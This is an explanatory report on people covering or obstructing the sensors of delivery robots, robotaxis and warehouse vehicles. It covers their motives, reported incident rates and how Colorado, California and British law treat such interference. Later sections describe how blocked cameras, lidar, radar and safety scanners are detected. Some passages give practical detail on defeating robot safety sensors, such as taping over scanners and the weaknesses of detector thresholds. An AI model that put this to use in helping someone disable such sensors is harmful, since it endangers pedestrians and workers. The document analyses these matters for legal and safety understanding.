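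It takes many hours of observation to catch a rare event. For *Robots Among Us* (2022), a study in San José, California, students watched delivery robots for twelve hours in total. If people interfere with one trip in a hundred and a trip takes half an hour, an observer who follows one robot after another for twelve hours has about a one in five chance of seeing any interference. The chance of seeing someone cover a sensor is even lower, because that is rarer than interference in general.

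The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* (2019) describes a prank lasting more than a minute, in which students in Berkeley, California, put a delivery robot behind a traffic barrier before it had collected a burrito. The robot belonged to Kiwibot, a start-up whose machines had a digital face. Its sensors presumably worked throughout, but a member of staff had to rescue the order.

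A robot's face may be part of the reason people kick it. Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who studies people's emotional connection to robots, explains in The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* that movement and faces lead people to perceive a robot as alive. Some may enjoy taking out their aggression on something that seems alive but can't feel pain. Darling thought that tension over the technology industry might matter more in the San Francisco area. Her explanation is about kicking, and it may not extend to putting a sticker on a lens.

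### Objections to cameras and to lost work

People who dislike being filmed have a direct reason to cover a camera. Berkeley residents told The Bold Italic that they were uneasy about robots recording pedestrians and about who was watching through them. A passer-by in Philadelphia called the Uber Eats robots "police surveillance bots". The Philadelphia Inquirer found no proof that the city's robots worked with the police, but noted that other companies had given police footage from theirs. Serve Robotics, for example, gave the Los Angeles police footage from a robot in 2023, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop, Shattering Glass Everywhere*.

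A robot may use the same camera to record pedestrians and to avoid them, so someone who covers it for privacy may unintentionally affect how the robot drives. In the reports so far, people have complained about privacy but have not said that they covered anything.

Fear of losing work is another grievance. It may have motivated the man who trapped the Denver Waymos, though his motive is unknown. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car was registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. In Berkeley, the student government objected to the pay of Kiwibot's supervisors in Colombia, who earned less than $2 an hour.

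General irritation can lead someone to interfere with a robot. In April 2019, a man who told police he was sick of the Kiwibots put one in the trunk of his car, as Berkeleyside's *Police* (2019) reports. Police followed its GPS signal to a parking area, then had the robot move by remote control so they could listen for the noise.

### Workers and owners

Workers and owners may want to bypass a sensor for a different reason, to keep the robot running. Suppose a loose strip of packaging in a warehouse aisle keeps setting off a transport vehicle's safety scanner. Each time, the vehicle stops and somebody has to walk over and restart it, while the day's targets stay the same. The scanner is working correctly, but the person restarting the vehicle sees it as the cause of the delay. The over-cautious software that Wan studied could also tempt people to bypass sensors.

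Some owners do the same at home, taping over a robot vacuum cleaner's cliff sensors so that it will cross a black rug. Neither the owner nor the worker wants to harm the machine, but their interference is potentially more dangerous than a protester's. A protester uses a cone to stop a car, while a worker who gets round a scanner keeps the vehicle running without its protection. The worker may also do this every shift, out of public view, until it seems a normal part of the job.

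### How often it happens

Articles about robot vandalism most readily quote a figure of about 1,600 incidents in Kiwibot's first 80,000 deliveries. It comes from the company's chief executive, Felipe Chávez, who gave it to The Bold Italic around the winter of 2019–20. He was referring to deliveries in Berkeley during which someone reported vandalism, which make up 2% of the total. The Bold Italic's article doesn't define vandalism or break the incidents down by type, so the 1,600 could include kicking, tipping, trapping, theft and covered cameras in any proportion.

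The total of 80,000 is uncertain too. One Kiwibot courier told The New York Times in November 2019 that he and his colleagues delivered nearly half his orders entirely on foot or by Segway. If that was typical, and if Kiwibot counted such orders among the 80,000, the rate for trips that a robot made would be nearly 4%.

Wilkins repeats the figure and adds that, at $2,500 per robot, the damage must mount up quickly. This doesn't follow, because most of the 1,600 incidents can't have destroyed a robot. In The Spoon's *How's My Programming?*, Chávez calls Berkeley "a war zone" for Kiwibot's robots. According to the same article, the company had 50 of them in 2018. Even if the fleet grew several times over, each robot would have averaged many incidents.

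More recent figures are vaguer. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that problems arose in less than 1% of 100,000 trips. Coco, a competitor, called such problems infrequent and said its robots' alarm tends to deter tampering. The article groups kicking, riding and defacing together. The lower rate at Serve may mean that people have become gentler with robots since 2019, or only that the two companies count different things.

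Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. Serve does not call the police or try to identify the person unless the situation is dangerous, so most of its incidents leave no police record. Avride publishes no count of incidents or complaints, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents to its transport department within 24 hours, but the case in that article involved a robot bumping into a pedestrian. In Chicago, a petition against the robots has gathered more than 1,000 incident reports from the public. Residents who want the robots gone are likely to report blocked sidewalks and near collisions but have little reason to report a sticker on a camera.

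The cases that reach the public tend to make good video. The kicking in Philadelphia became news because a passing karaoke trolley had security cameras, and an influencer collective in Los Angeles posted its own clips of people beating a Coco robot. Tape over a lens is dull to watch and easy to miss. Serve's cleaners remove graffiti from its robots at night, and if a cleaner also peels a sticker off a camera, the only trace may be a few hours of bad images that nobody has looked at.

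## How obstruction differs from vandalism in intent, damage and law

Vandalism usually means deliberately damaging or defacing someone else's property. Covering a robot's sensor can be vandalism, but often it isn't, because the cover comes off and the sensor works as before. It may still be a crime, since several offences don't require damage. A sticker over a lens can also put people in more danger than a long scratch on the robot's body.

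### Four questions about a covered sensor

People who disagree about these cases are often answering different questions, and some are thinking about who has authority over the robot. An owner may put tape on a vacuum cleaner, and an operator may cover a lidar during a test, just as either may switch the machine off. A passer-by has no such right. A warehouse worker has limited authority, because the employer lets the worker start, stop and load a vehicle but not disable the sensors that protect other people.

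Someone who puts a cone on a driverless car intends to change what the car does, while someone who smashes its lidar intends to damage property. Intent is separate from motive, so a person who breaks a camera out of concern for privacy has still broken it on purpose. Criminal damage in England also covers recklessness, such as when a person who only wants to stop a robot realises that glue could ruin the lens and uses it anyway.

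The effects that remain after the cover is removed also matter. There may be none, or the owner may be left with glue, a scratched sensor window or a cleaning bill. Even if the sensor is spotless, the robot may have made no deliveries all afternoon. This lost time and service is called loss of use, and it can occur without physical damage. Much of the legal disagreement is about whether cleaning costs and loss of use count as damage.

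The last factor is the danger to other people that the person could have foreseen. This depends on what was apparent at the time, so the fact that nobody was hurt doesn't excuse a reckless act. The danger is harder to judge with a robot than with a car whose brakes have been cut, because a passer-by can't tell whether the robot will detect the cover and stop or fail to detect it and keep driving.

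| Case | Authority over the robot | Likely intention | What is left afterwards | Foreseeable danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone on an empty robotaxi | None | To stop the car | Usually nothing | A stopped car in traffic |
| Sticker on a delivery robot's camera | None | Play, privacy or stopping the robot | Perhaps glue | Slight if the robot stops, serious if it drives on |
| Paint that needs a solvent | None | To mark the robot or stop it | A cleaning bill, perhaps a spoiled lens | As for the sticker, but for longer |
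| Owner's tape on a vacuum cleaner | Full | To get a rug cleaned | Perhaps glue | A fall down the stairs |
| Worker's tape on a safety scanner | To use the vehicle, not to disable its protection | To keep the vehicle moving | Usually nothing | A vehicle that may not stop for a person |

The worker's tape is the hardest of the five to call vandalism, although it is probably the most dangerous. The paint looks most like vandalism, but if the robot detects it and stays where it is, the only harm may be the company's cleaning bill.

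### Protest, vandalism or hazard

The argument for calling a cone a protest is that anyone can remove it. The San Francisco activists used no tools and left no mark, and their own rules limited them to empty cars away from bus routes. On this view, a cone is like a sit-in, which inconveniences people to make a point and then ends.

The comparison with a sit-in has a weakness, because a cone keeps the robot stopped after the protester has left. A person sitting in front of a robot has to stay there, and can see if an ambulance needs to get past and move out of the way. The obstruction is reversible, but somebody has to come and remove the cone, usually an employee of the company.

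Waymo called the San Francisco cones vandalism in 2023. After the Denver incidents of 2026, its spokesman Dan Mahoney said that "vandalism of any kind is unacceptable", according to Tangermann. The company's complaint is partly about cost, since somebody has to fetch or clean the car and it carries no passengers in the meantime.

"Interference" or "tampering" describes using a cone to obstruct a driverless car better than "vandalism" does, and neither word implies that the act was harmless. Activists can fairly point out that marches and strikes also cost companies money and are not called vandalism. However, the person with the cone takes control of somebody else's car, which goes further than a striker withholding their own labour.

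The cost of repairing damage can be a poor measure of danger, though both sides give damage a lot of weight. A thin film over a sensor may cost nothing to remove, but while it is there the robot may fail to detect a child. If the law graded these acts by the repair bill, covering the sensor would go unpunished, while scratching the robot's body would be punished even though a scratch has no effect on how the robot drives.

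The activists' best reply is that a cone on a stationary, empty car is about as safe as interference gets, and that a car which becomes dangerous when somebody covers a sensor should not be on the road. Designers should make cars that stay safe when a sensor is covered, since they have to plan for mud anyway. But that doesn't excuse the person who covers it, just as expecting drivers to cope with a burst tyre doesn't give anyone permission to puncture one.

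A company that tells regulators its robots detect blocked sensors and stop safely can't easily argue in court that covering a sensor was obviously dangerous. It could correctly reply that no detection system is perfect, but it may be reluctant to say so in public.

### The Denver case

Prosecutors in Denver had to consider the question of damage in the autumn of 2026. Waymo started offering rides in the city in September, and by late November it had counted at least 30 incidents in which a man trapped its cars and threw eggs at them, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which draws on a press report. The man would stop his car in front of a Waymo and put traffic cones around it so that it could not leave. He drove off after throwing the eggs. A Waymo investigator reported seven of the incidents to the police.

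The police had photographs and video of the man and knew which company owned the Corolla, but they had not publicly identified him by late November. There was also a legal obstacle to prosecuting him. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," said Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney, in a statement that Tangermann quotes.

This did not settle the matter. Jablow also said that his office was collecting evidence of possible damage to the cars and would work with the city attorney, who handles the city's own legal business, to find a way to make the man stop. According to Slashdot's summary, prosecutors declined to file charges and treated the case as a civil matter. On 3 December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating whether the man had committed a crime.

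Waymo disagreed about the damage, telling the press that it had to take the affected cars out of service and clean them. Every report gives a figure of about $2,000, but the reports differ on what it covers. Tangermann gives it as the rough total cost of the incidents, just after mentioning seven eggings in October. Slashdot and Stumpf apply it to cleaning alone, and Stumpf gives it as a maximum. The figure works out to about $67 per incident if it covers 30 incidents, or about $286 if it covers seven. If it covers only cleaning, it excludes lost fares, for which Waymo has given no public figure.

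The two sides partly meant different things by damage. Jablow meant physical harm to the cars, while Waymo meant lost money and service, for which a civil court can award "damages" even when nothing is broken.

The case also combines blocking a car's path with soiling it. The cars correctly detected the Corolla and the cones and stopped. The eggs landed on cars that were already stationary. These accounts include no report of egg on a sensor or of any effect on how a car drove afterwards. Waymo might withdraw an egg-covered car to protect its sensors, or because passengers would not want to get into it. The Denver case is therefore useful evidence of how prosecutors think about damage, but not of how robots respond to soiling.

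#### Whether Colorado law requires damage

In Colorado, interfering with property can be a crime even if it causes no damage, so Jablow was wrong if he meant otherwise. Counsel Stack's *Second degree criminal tampering* (2026) gives the text of one such offence, which consists of tampering with another's property with intent to cause injury, inconvenience or annoyance. The people who trapped a taxi and egged it presumably had that intent. The maximum penalty is 120 days in jail and a $750 fine, according to the law firm Shouse Law.

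It is unclear what "tampers" covers. The section doesn't define it, but under Colorado's general criminal definitions it includes improperly interfering with something and meddling with it. Throwing an egg at a car seems to fit, because the egg hits the car and changes its condition. Standing cones on the road around the car fits less well, since the man may never have touched it. Putting tape over a camera would be a clearer case of tampering than either.

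Jablow did not mention this offence in the remarks that these reports quote. Prosecutors may doubt that it applies, or they may see little point in a minor charge against a man they can't name. First-degree tampering looks harder to prove, because prosecutors would have to show that a robotaxi company is a utility or an institution that protects health or safety, under the text in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 18-4-505*.

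Colorado also makes it a civil infraction to knowingly project a "missile", which can be any object or substance, at a vehicle (Justia, *2022 Colorado Code*, 2022). The eggs fit this description almost exactly, and the rule doesn't require damage. A civil infraction is not a crime, so the rule could apply even if Jablow was right.

The offence of tampering with a motor vehicle is harder to interpret. According to Pocket Law's *Tampering with a motor vehicle*, it applies to a person who, with criminal intent and without the owner's consent, "scratches, mars, marks, or otherwise damages" a vehicle. The word "otherwise" suggests that a mark counts only if it is a kind of damage, which would support the district attorney. The same section forbids adding a substance or liquid to the petrol tank, carburettor, oil, radiator or "any other part". Egg is certainly a substance, but a court might limit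 "any other part" to parts that hold fluids, like the ones listed.

### Great Britain: is it damage if it washes off?

England and Wales have no general offence called vandalism. The nearest equivalent is in the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly destroy or damage another person's property without lawful excuse. The Act does not define damage, so judges have had to decide whether marks that wash off count.

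In *A (a juvenile) v R* (1978), a young football supporter spat on a police sergeant's raincoat. The Crown Court found no damage, because a damp cloth would have cleaned the coat, and a service raincoat is made to get wet. The court accepted that spit could damage a more delicate garment.

*Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset* (1986) had the opposite outcome. Protesters had painted human silhouettes on a Bristol pavement in water-soluble whitewash to mark the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. They argued that rain and pedestrians would soon have removed the paint, but the council had sent a team to clean it off with water jets. The Crown Court held that the pavement was damaged because the paint had caused the council expense and inconvenience.

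*R v Fiak* (2005) carries more weight than either, because it comes from the Court of Appeal, whose decisions bind lower courts. A man in a police cell put a blanket in the toilet and kept flushing until water flooded the floor. Although the water was clean and nothing broke, the court upheld his conviction because the police could not use the blanket until it was clean and dry, or the flooded cells until someone mopped them.

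Interfering with property does not always count as damage in law. In *Drake v DPP* (1994), the High Court held that clamping a car's wheel did not damage the car, although nobody could drive it, because the clamp was attached without altering the car. In *Morphitis v Salmon* (1990), a scratch on scaffolding was not damage either, because scaffolding gets scratched in normal use and the mark did not make it less useful or valuable.

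None of these cases involved a robot, but they suggest some answers. A smear that a passing employee can wipe off with a sleeve is like the spit on the raincoat. Paint that needs a solvent is almost certainly damage, and water-soluble paint probably is too if the operator has to send someone to clean it. A cone, or tape that peels off cleanly, is closer to the wheel clamp. A sensor window might resemble the delicate garment more than the raincoat, because a faint residue that nobody would notice on a bumper can impair a lidar.

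On this reasoning, an English prosecutor could have treated the Denver eggs as damage. Waymo had to pay for cleaning, as the council did in Bristol, and temporarily lost the use of its cars, as the police did with their cells. The cones alone would probably not have counted as damage.

Reversibility can also help a protester who relies on the human right to protest. In 2022 the Court of Appeal considered legal questions raised by the acquittal of four people who had helped topple the statue of Edward Colston, a slave trader, in Bristol. It held that the right does not protect people who cause significant damage to property. If the damage is minor or temporary, though, a court may have to consider whether a conviction would be disproportionate. The activists' argument therefore has some legal force in England, but only as one factor in a court's decision.

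Scottish law depends less on physical damage. In *HM Advocate v Wilson* (1983), a worker was accused of pressing an emergency stop button at the Hunterston B nuclear power station without good reason. A turbine stood idle for about 28 hours, and replacing the electricity cost £147,000, but neither the button nor the turbine was damaged. The court decided by a majority that the Scottish offence of malicious mischief could cover such financial loss. Deliberately stopping a robotaxi with a cone is similar, though on a much smaller scale, so it might be easier to prosecute in Scotland than in England.

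### Great Britain: tampering with sensors

British law also has a tampering offence that does not require damage. Section 25 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to tamper with the brake or other part of a motor vehicle's "mechanism" without lawful authority or reasonable cause. For a long time, it was unclear whether a sensor was part of the mechanism.

The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend law reform in Britain, reviewed the law on self-driving vehicles. *Automated Vehicles*, a summary of their 2018 consultation paper, lists spraying paint or mud over sensors among the new kinds of mischief that people feared. A court had already held that exposed ignition wires were part of a car's mechanism. The commissions thought sensors would be too, but said this was not entirely certain.

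The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their final recommendations just over three years later. *Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports that most conceivable forms of interference, including spray-painting sensors, were already crimes, so the law needed only small changes. One was to extend section 25 to anything physically part of an automated vehicle, explicitly including its sensors and software.

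Parliament made a similar change in section 55 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which extends "mechanism" to equipment in or on a vehicle that is designed to let something other than a person inside control the vehicle's motion, or to facilitate such control. The definition also covers software and data stored in that equipment, but doesn't mention sensors. The section came into force on 1 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records.

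A driverless car's lidar clearly fits this definition, since the car uses it to steer. A reversing camera that only shows the driver a picture probably does not, because a person inside is still in control. The Act also does not define "tampers". Putting tape over a lens seems to qualify because it interferes with what the equipment does. A cone standing in the road does not touch the equipment, and it is arguable whether placing one on the bonnet counts as tampering.

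Delivery robots have less legal protection. The commissions' terms of reference in 2018 excluded robots that travel on pavements, and section 25 applies only to motor vehicles. Whether a small machine built for the pavement counts as one is arguable. Criminal damage covers any property but requires damage, so covering a delivery robot's camera with tape that comes off cleanly might be neither offence.

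The 2022 summary describes a comparable gap, using the example of people lifting an automated pizza delivery vehicle onto the roof of a bus shelter. The vehicle is undamaged but can't make deliveries, and the offence of taking a vehicle without consent in England and Wales did not seem to apply to a machine that carries no people. The commissions recommended extending that offence to all motor vehicles.

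### Great Britain: danger without damage

A harmless-looking cover can be more dangerous than a scratch, and English law addresses that kind of danger. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on or over a road, or to interfere with a motor vehicle or traffic equipment, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The person must act intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, but need not cause any damage. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, whereas tampering under section 25 carries only a fine.

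The offence requires an intention to interfere, but not to hurt anyone. A prankster who covers a sensor on a robotaxi in moving traffic could be guilty even if he expected the car to stop safely, because the test is whether a reasonable person would have realised the danger. Jurors could find this hard to judge, since they know that cutting a brake pipe is dangerous but may not know what a driverless car does when one of its many sensors is covered. The case would be weak if someone put a cone on an empty car in a quiet street, but much stronger if the cone stopped a car just past a blind bend.

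If someone dies, prosecutors might add a charge of manslaughter, arguing that a dangerous crime caused the death. The Court of Appeal accepted this reasoning in *R v Meeking* (2012), where a passenger pulled the handbrake of a moving car during an argument, causing a crash that killed the driver. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted criticism of this use of manslaughter and recommended a specific aggravated offence in England and Wales for dangerous interference that results in an automated vehicle causing death or serious injury. Section 22A doesn't apply in Scotland, where prosecutors can use the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct.

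A separate rule applies in factories and warehouses. Section 8 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 prohibits anyone from intentionally or recklessly interfering with or misusing equipment that the law requires for health and safety. This covers a worker who tapes over a safety scanner, even if the tape can be peeled off and the worker was trying to meet a target. The employer may also be liable, for example if managers knew about the tape and tolerated it for the sake of output.

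The owner of the vacuum cleaner commits none of these offences, because the machine is his, it is not on a road, and his living room is not a workplace. If the machine fell on a visitor, he might have to pay compensation for negligence.

### California and delivery-robot laws

California's vandalism law, section 594 of the Penal Code, applies to anyone who maliciously damages or destroys another person's property or defaces it with graffiti. Prosecutors can charge the offence as a felony if the harm is $400 or more. Both Denver averages, $67 and $286 per incident, are below that.

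Marks do not have to be permanent to count as graffiti. In *In re Nicholas Y.* (2000), a boy who had written on the window of a cinema's projection booth with a marker pen argued that the ink would come off the glass. The appeal court ruled that he had still defaced the window. The same reasoning should apply to paint on a camera lens. It is less clear whether plain tape would count, because the law defines graffiti as something written, marked, etched, scratched, drawn or painted.

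Section 10852 of California's Vehicle Code is a better fit for tape over a sensor. Under it, nobody may wilfully "injure or tamper with" a vehicle without the owner's consent. Because the two are alternatives, tampering does not have to cause damage. A driver who found tape over her car's headlights would probably call that tampering, and tape over a robotaxi's camera seems no different.

State laws on delivery robots are of limited help against obstruction or vandalism because they mostly regulate the companies. They cover how heavy and fast a robot may be, what insurance it needs and when it must give way. Pennsylvania's 2020 law follows this pattern. It also treats the robots as pedestrians for traffic purposes, which does not give them a pedestrian's protection against assault and may make it harder to prosecute someone for tampering with a "vehicle".

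Prosecutors therefore tend to need offences that cover property in general. Colorado's second-degree tampering offence, for example, applies to any "property of another" and requires no damage, so it would protect a delivery robot as well as a car. In a state without an equivalent, someone who puts easily removed tape on a delivery robot may have committed no obvious property crime.

### Suing for interference

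An operator can also sue for trespass to chattels, a civil claim that most American states recognise for intentional interference with another person's movable property. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, limits the claim to interference that takes the property from its owner, impairs its condition, quality or value, prevents the owner from using it for a substantial time, or harms the owner or something else in which the owner has a legal interest.

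Loss of use can therefore be enough by itself. The Restatement's test for "substantial" is whether the time was long enough for a court to estimate the loss. A child who covers a delivery robot's camera with a hand for ten seconds causes no measurable loss. An operator who has to take a robotaxi off the road for an afternoon can estimate the lost fares from what similar cars earned that day. At $25 an hour, four hours off the road would mean $100 in lost fares.

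The California Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and Intel asked for a court order to stop the emails because they distracted its workers. The court refused, by four votes to three, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation, and it did not count lost working time as harm to the computers.

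Covering a sensor is a better basis for a claim than those emails, because it impairs the machine. The operator would still have to prove how long the robot was out of use, and might face the argument that it lost nothing because it had a spare. The House of Lords rejected a version of that argument for England in *The Mediana* (1900). A ship had damaged a lightship, and the harbour authority had put its reserve vessel in place. The authority could recover substantial damages for the loss of its lightship even though it had not needed to hire another.

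A lawsuit over a single sticker would cost far more than it could recover. Suing makes more sense against someone who keeps coming back, because a court can order that person to stop. In Denver, Waymo would first have to identify the man, but it could then point to the cars it had to withdraw and clean. Intel could not show that kind of effect on the property itself.

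## Detecting that a sensor is covered

A robot can respond to a covered sensor only if its software detects the cover, and the sensor often reports no fault. A camera behind a sticker, for example, still delivers pictures on time, so the software has to work out from the pictures, or from something else on the robot, that they no longer show the street. This is called blockage detection. It takes several forms because a check that finds dried mud on a lens may miss water and can't be used on a radar.

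### Checks on camera pictures

#### Regions that stay the same

When a robot drives, nearly everything in its camera picture moves. If a patch keeps the same position and brightness for several seconds of driving, something on the lens is probably causing it. The software can measure how much each small region varies from frame to frame and flag those that hardly change. This takes little computing power and no training data.

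The check suits dirt that stays in place. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) separates static soiling, such as thick mud that dries in place, from dynamic soiling, which is mostly water and foam. A sticker would behave like dried mud, but running water keeps changing, so the check can miss it. A cloudless sky or a visible part of the robot's own body can also look constant through a clean lens, so designers have to allow for both. The check doesn't work while the robot is standing still, because a still scene also gives a constant picture.

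#### Loss of sharpness

Most covers remove fine detail, which software can measure as the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a detector for surveillance cameras that uses this measure. It compares each picture with an average of recent clean ones (12 in the main test). It reports a cover if the detail falls below 45% of that average and the overall brightness changes by between 20 and 45 steps on a scale of 256. The upper limit is meant to prevent false reports when somebody switches off the lights.

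The average excludes pictures that raise an alarm. When the team tried a version that averaged every picture, it stopped reporting a lasting cover, because the covered pictures gradually lowered the average. The rule helps less against a film that builds up over days. Each picture is only slightly less detailed than the last, so the average falls along with the pictures and the detail may never drop below 45% of it.

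If a camera is already covered at start-up, the detector has no clean pictures to compare against. It therefore uses fixed limits for the first few frames and treats the camera as covered if the picture is nearly black or nearly featureless. An unlit garage could presumably also trigger this check.

It is harder to detect a covered camera on a robot than on a surveillance system, where the camera looks at the same scene all day. When a delivery robot turns from a shop window to a plain wall, the image loses detail even though the lens is clean. Schreiber and colleagues used sharpness and the spread of pixel values to label covered-camera pictures in their farm recordings. Sun glare made the labelling program mark some pictures as covered although the path was still visible, so the team had to check the labels by hand.

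#### Neural networks that mark dirt

A neural network can learn to mark the parts of a picture affected by dirt on the lens. Much of this work comes from the car-parts company Valeo. For *SoilingNet* (2019), Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues collected 76,448 pictures from cameras around a car, and people outlined the dirt. *SoilingNet* distinguishes opaque soiling, which hides the scene completely, from transparent soiling, which blurs or distorts it. *WoodScape* (2019) describes a collection that includes the public part of these pictures. It reports that opaque soiling usually comes from mud or dust and transparent soiling from water or ice, although water often produces opaque patches too.

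The first network gave each square tile of the picture a label. *TiledSoilingNet* instead estimated the share of each tile that each kind of soiling covered, because one tile often contains several kinds. In 2025, Beránek and colleagues labelled individual pixels. Finer labelling lets the robot keep using the clean parts of a picture, but it takes more computing. The output stage of *TiledSoilingNet* ran about ten times as fast as an equivalent stage labelling every pixel.

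These networks were trained on mud, dust, water and similar soiling. A sticker fits the definition of opaque soiling, so the networks would probably mark it, but the scores below don't show how reliably.

### How well the camera checks work

The measurements in this table are not directly comparable, because some count video clips, some count pictures and some count parts of a picture.

| Test | Material | Correct detections | False alarms |
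|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, fixed rules | Video clips with simulated covers | 93.8% of covered clips | 3.8% of clean clips, 10% of clips with a change of light |
| Ma and colleagues, fixed rules | Photographs from two outdoor cameras with really obstructed lenses | 19.5–38.6% of obstructed pictures | 0–0.9% of normal pictures |
| Ma and colleagues, trained network | Simulated tampering, same camera as in training | 89% of tampered frames | 4.9% of normal frames |
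| Uřičář and colleagues, trained network | Tiles from four car cameras | 98.9–99.9% of soiled tiles | 29–41% of flagged tiles |
| Beránek and colleagues, trained network | 497 pictures from soiled car cameras | 94.0% of all pixels labelled correctly | Not given separately |

The first two rows are for the same set of rules. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated covers were close in strength to the detector's settings, which could inflate the result. When they varied the strength more widely, detection was best within the range of brightness changes that the rules accept and declined beyond it. The rules missed most of the obstructed lenses in the real photographs, which were a stricter test.

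The extra rules also helped little with covers alone. A simple check for loss of detail detected 96.3% of the simulated covers, with false alarms in 5% of clean clips and 5% of clips with a lighting change.

The trained network in the third row did well on the camera it was trained on, but on a second camera, no setting detected any tampering while keeping false alarms to 5%. The recordings came from UHCTD, a public dataset in which the tampering is computer-generated, according to *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (2023). The 89% score is for moved and defocused cameras as well as covered ones.

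Uřičář and colleagues had the same difficulty with a new viewpoint. They trained a network on pictures from a car's front and rear cameras and tested it on all four cameras, where it flagged 30% of the clean pictures as dirty. In a separate test on front and rear pictures, it flagged 17 of 14,617 clean ones. So nearly all the errors in the four-camera test must have come from the side cameras, where the network would have flagged about 60% of the clean pictures. A delivery robot with twelve cameras would need training pictures from all of them, or at least from every camera position.

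When the team trained the network on all four cameras, it wrongly flagged only 21 of 29,354 clean pictures. This total seems to include pictures the network was trained on, since it equals the 22,015 clean training pictures plus the 7,339 clean test pictures listed in the paper. The result may therefore understate the error rate on new pictures. A comparison of training methods in the same paper gives detection rates of only 52% to 58%, with false-positive rates of 14% to 16%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of results.

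The published split of the WoodScape dataset has data leakage. The public pictures come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the split put frames from the same run in both training and testing. Beránek and colleagues divided the pictures again so that each run stayed together. Their best network in the main comparison then reached 94.0%, compared with the 87.4% reported for *TiledSoilingNet*. The difference doesn't measure the improvement exactly, because *TiledSoilingNet* was trained on Valeo's full collection and the newer networks on the 5,000 public pictures.

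Pixel accuracy also counts only the area a network gets wrong, so missing a patch that covers 1% of the picture lowers the score by one percentage point, even if the patch hides a child straight ahead. Beránek and colleagues also found 685 pictures whose labels had plainly wrong outlines and about 1,375 in which the labellers had applied the categories inconsistently.

### Checks on lidar data

A lidar check can divide the scan into sectors and look for sectors with unusually many short readings or unusually few readings of any kind. Wide sectors can miss small patches. Schreiber and colleagues' rule for labelling covered scans used the median of a 215-degree view, so mud across 20 degrees would never have triggered it. Sectors of 10 degrees would catch such a patch, but a wall or a person's leg close to the robot could also trigger the check.

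Missing readings are harder to interpret, because open space produces them too. The lower beams of a tilted or multi-layer lidar normally hit the ground, so missing readings from those beams are a stronger sign of a covered sensor than missing readings from beams pointing at the sky. Wet ground can also cause missing readings by reflecting the light away from the robot. The software can wait to see whether the gap persists on dry ground, but this delays the warning.

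Some methods for detecting lidar faults measure noise instead. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) scores each small part of the view by whether neighbouring points lie at similar distances. A car gives a smooth cluster of distances, while raindrops and dust give scattered ones. The score also accounts for unusually weak echoes. Using more than 10,000 miles of recordings from trucks, the team found that the score picked out bad weather, road dust and electrical interference, which caused noise in one badly shielded lidar near a mobile-phone mast.

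This method could easily miss a solid cover, because the cover causes very short or missing readings, which don't look like scattered noise. The results therefore support using the score to detect rain and dust, alongside a separate check for missing and very short readings.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization* (2024) trains a small neural network to identify the type of disturbance, such as rain, so that the software can apply a suitable filter. Filtering can remove false points but can't recover data that a cover has blocked.

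*LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction* (Memon, Krayani and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether software can predict when one passing vehicle will hide another from a stationary lidar. It did not test covered lidars, as its title may suggest. The recordings came from a two-lane street in Arizona. The software follows each vehicle, learns where vehicles tend to disappear from view, and predicts how a hidden one will move until it reappears.

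The paper illustrates this with a few vehicle tracks and gives no overall accuracy. In one example, the predictions went wrong when a vehicle stayed hidden for longer than in training. Nothing touched the lidar in any of these tests, so they don't show that the program could detect a dirty or covered one. The method might help a robot keep track of a cyclist hidden behind a bus.

### Checks on radar

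Radar receives a steady background of echoes from the road surface, kerbs, fences and parked cars. If this background fades while the robot drives down a built-up street, something may be covering the radar. In an empty car park or an open field, there may be few echoes even when the radar is uncovered, so the software must take the robot's location into account.

A cover doesn't always affect a radar's performance. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a film of water on the sensor can focus the radio waves in unwanted ways, while a layer of ice has no impact. Checking for a loss of performance is therefore more useful than checking for the cover itself. A radar covered in ice may pass its check in the morning and fail it when the ice starts to melt.

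Possenti and colleagues found that radar faults had been studied less than camera and lidar faults, so it is harder to estimate how often a radar check would miss a cover or raise a false alarm.

### Window monitoring in safety scanners

The safety laser scanner on a factory vehicle can check whether its own window is dirty or covered. It typically sends extra beams of light through the window at several points and measures how much gets through. If a moderate amount of light is lost, the scanner signals that the window needs cleaning. If more is lost, it switches off its safety output, which stops the vehicle.

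This check doesn't depend on the surroundings, so it works in an empty hall and while the vehicle is parked. It can detect dust that builds up over weeks as well as freshly applied tape. It might not detect a loose strip of packaging hanging a few centimetres in front of the window, but the scanner would normally detect the strip as an object and stop the vehicle.

The monitoring measures lost light, whatever the cause, so a scratched window can stop the vehicle just as a dusty one can. Frequent stops are therefore likely in dirty workplaces. Ordinary cameras have no direct equivalent because they only receive light, which is one reason camera checks must rely so heavily on the contents of the picture.

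### Comparing sensors with each other and with the robot's motion

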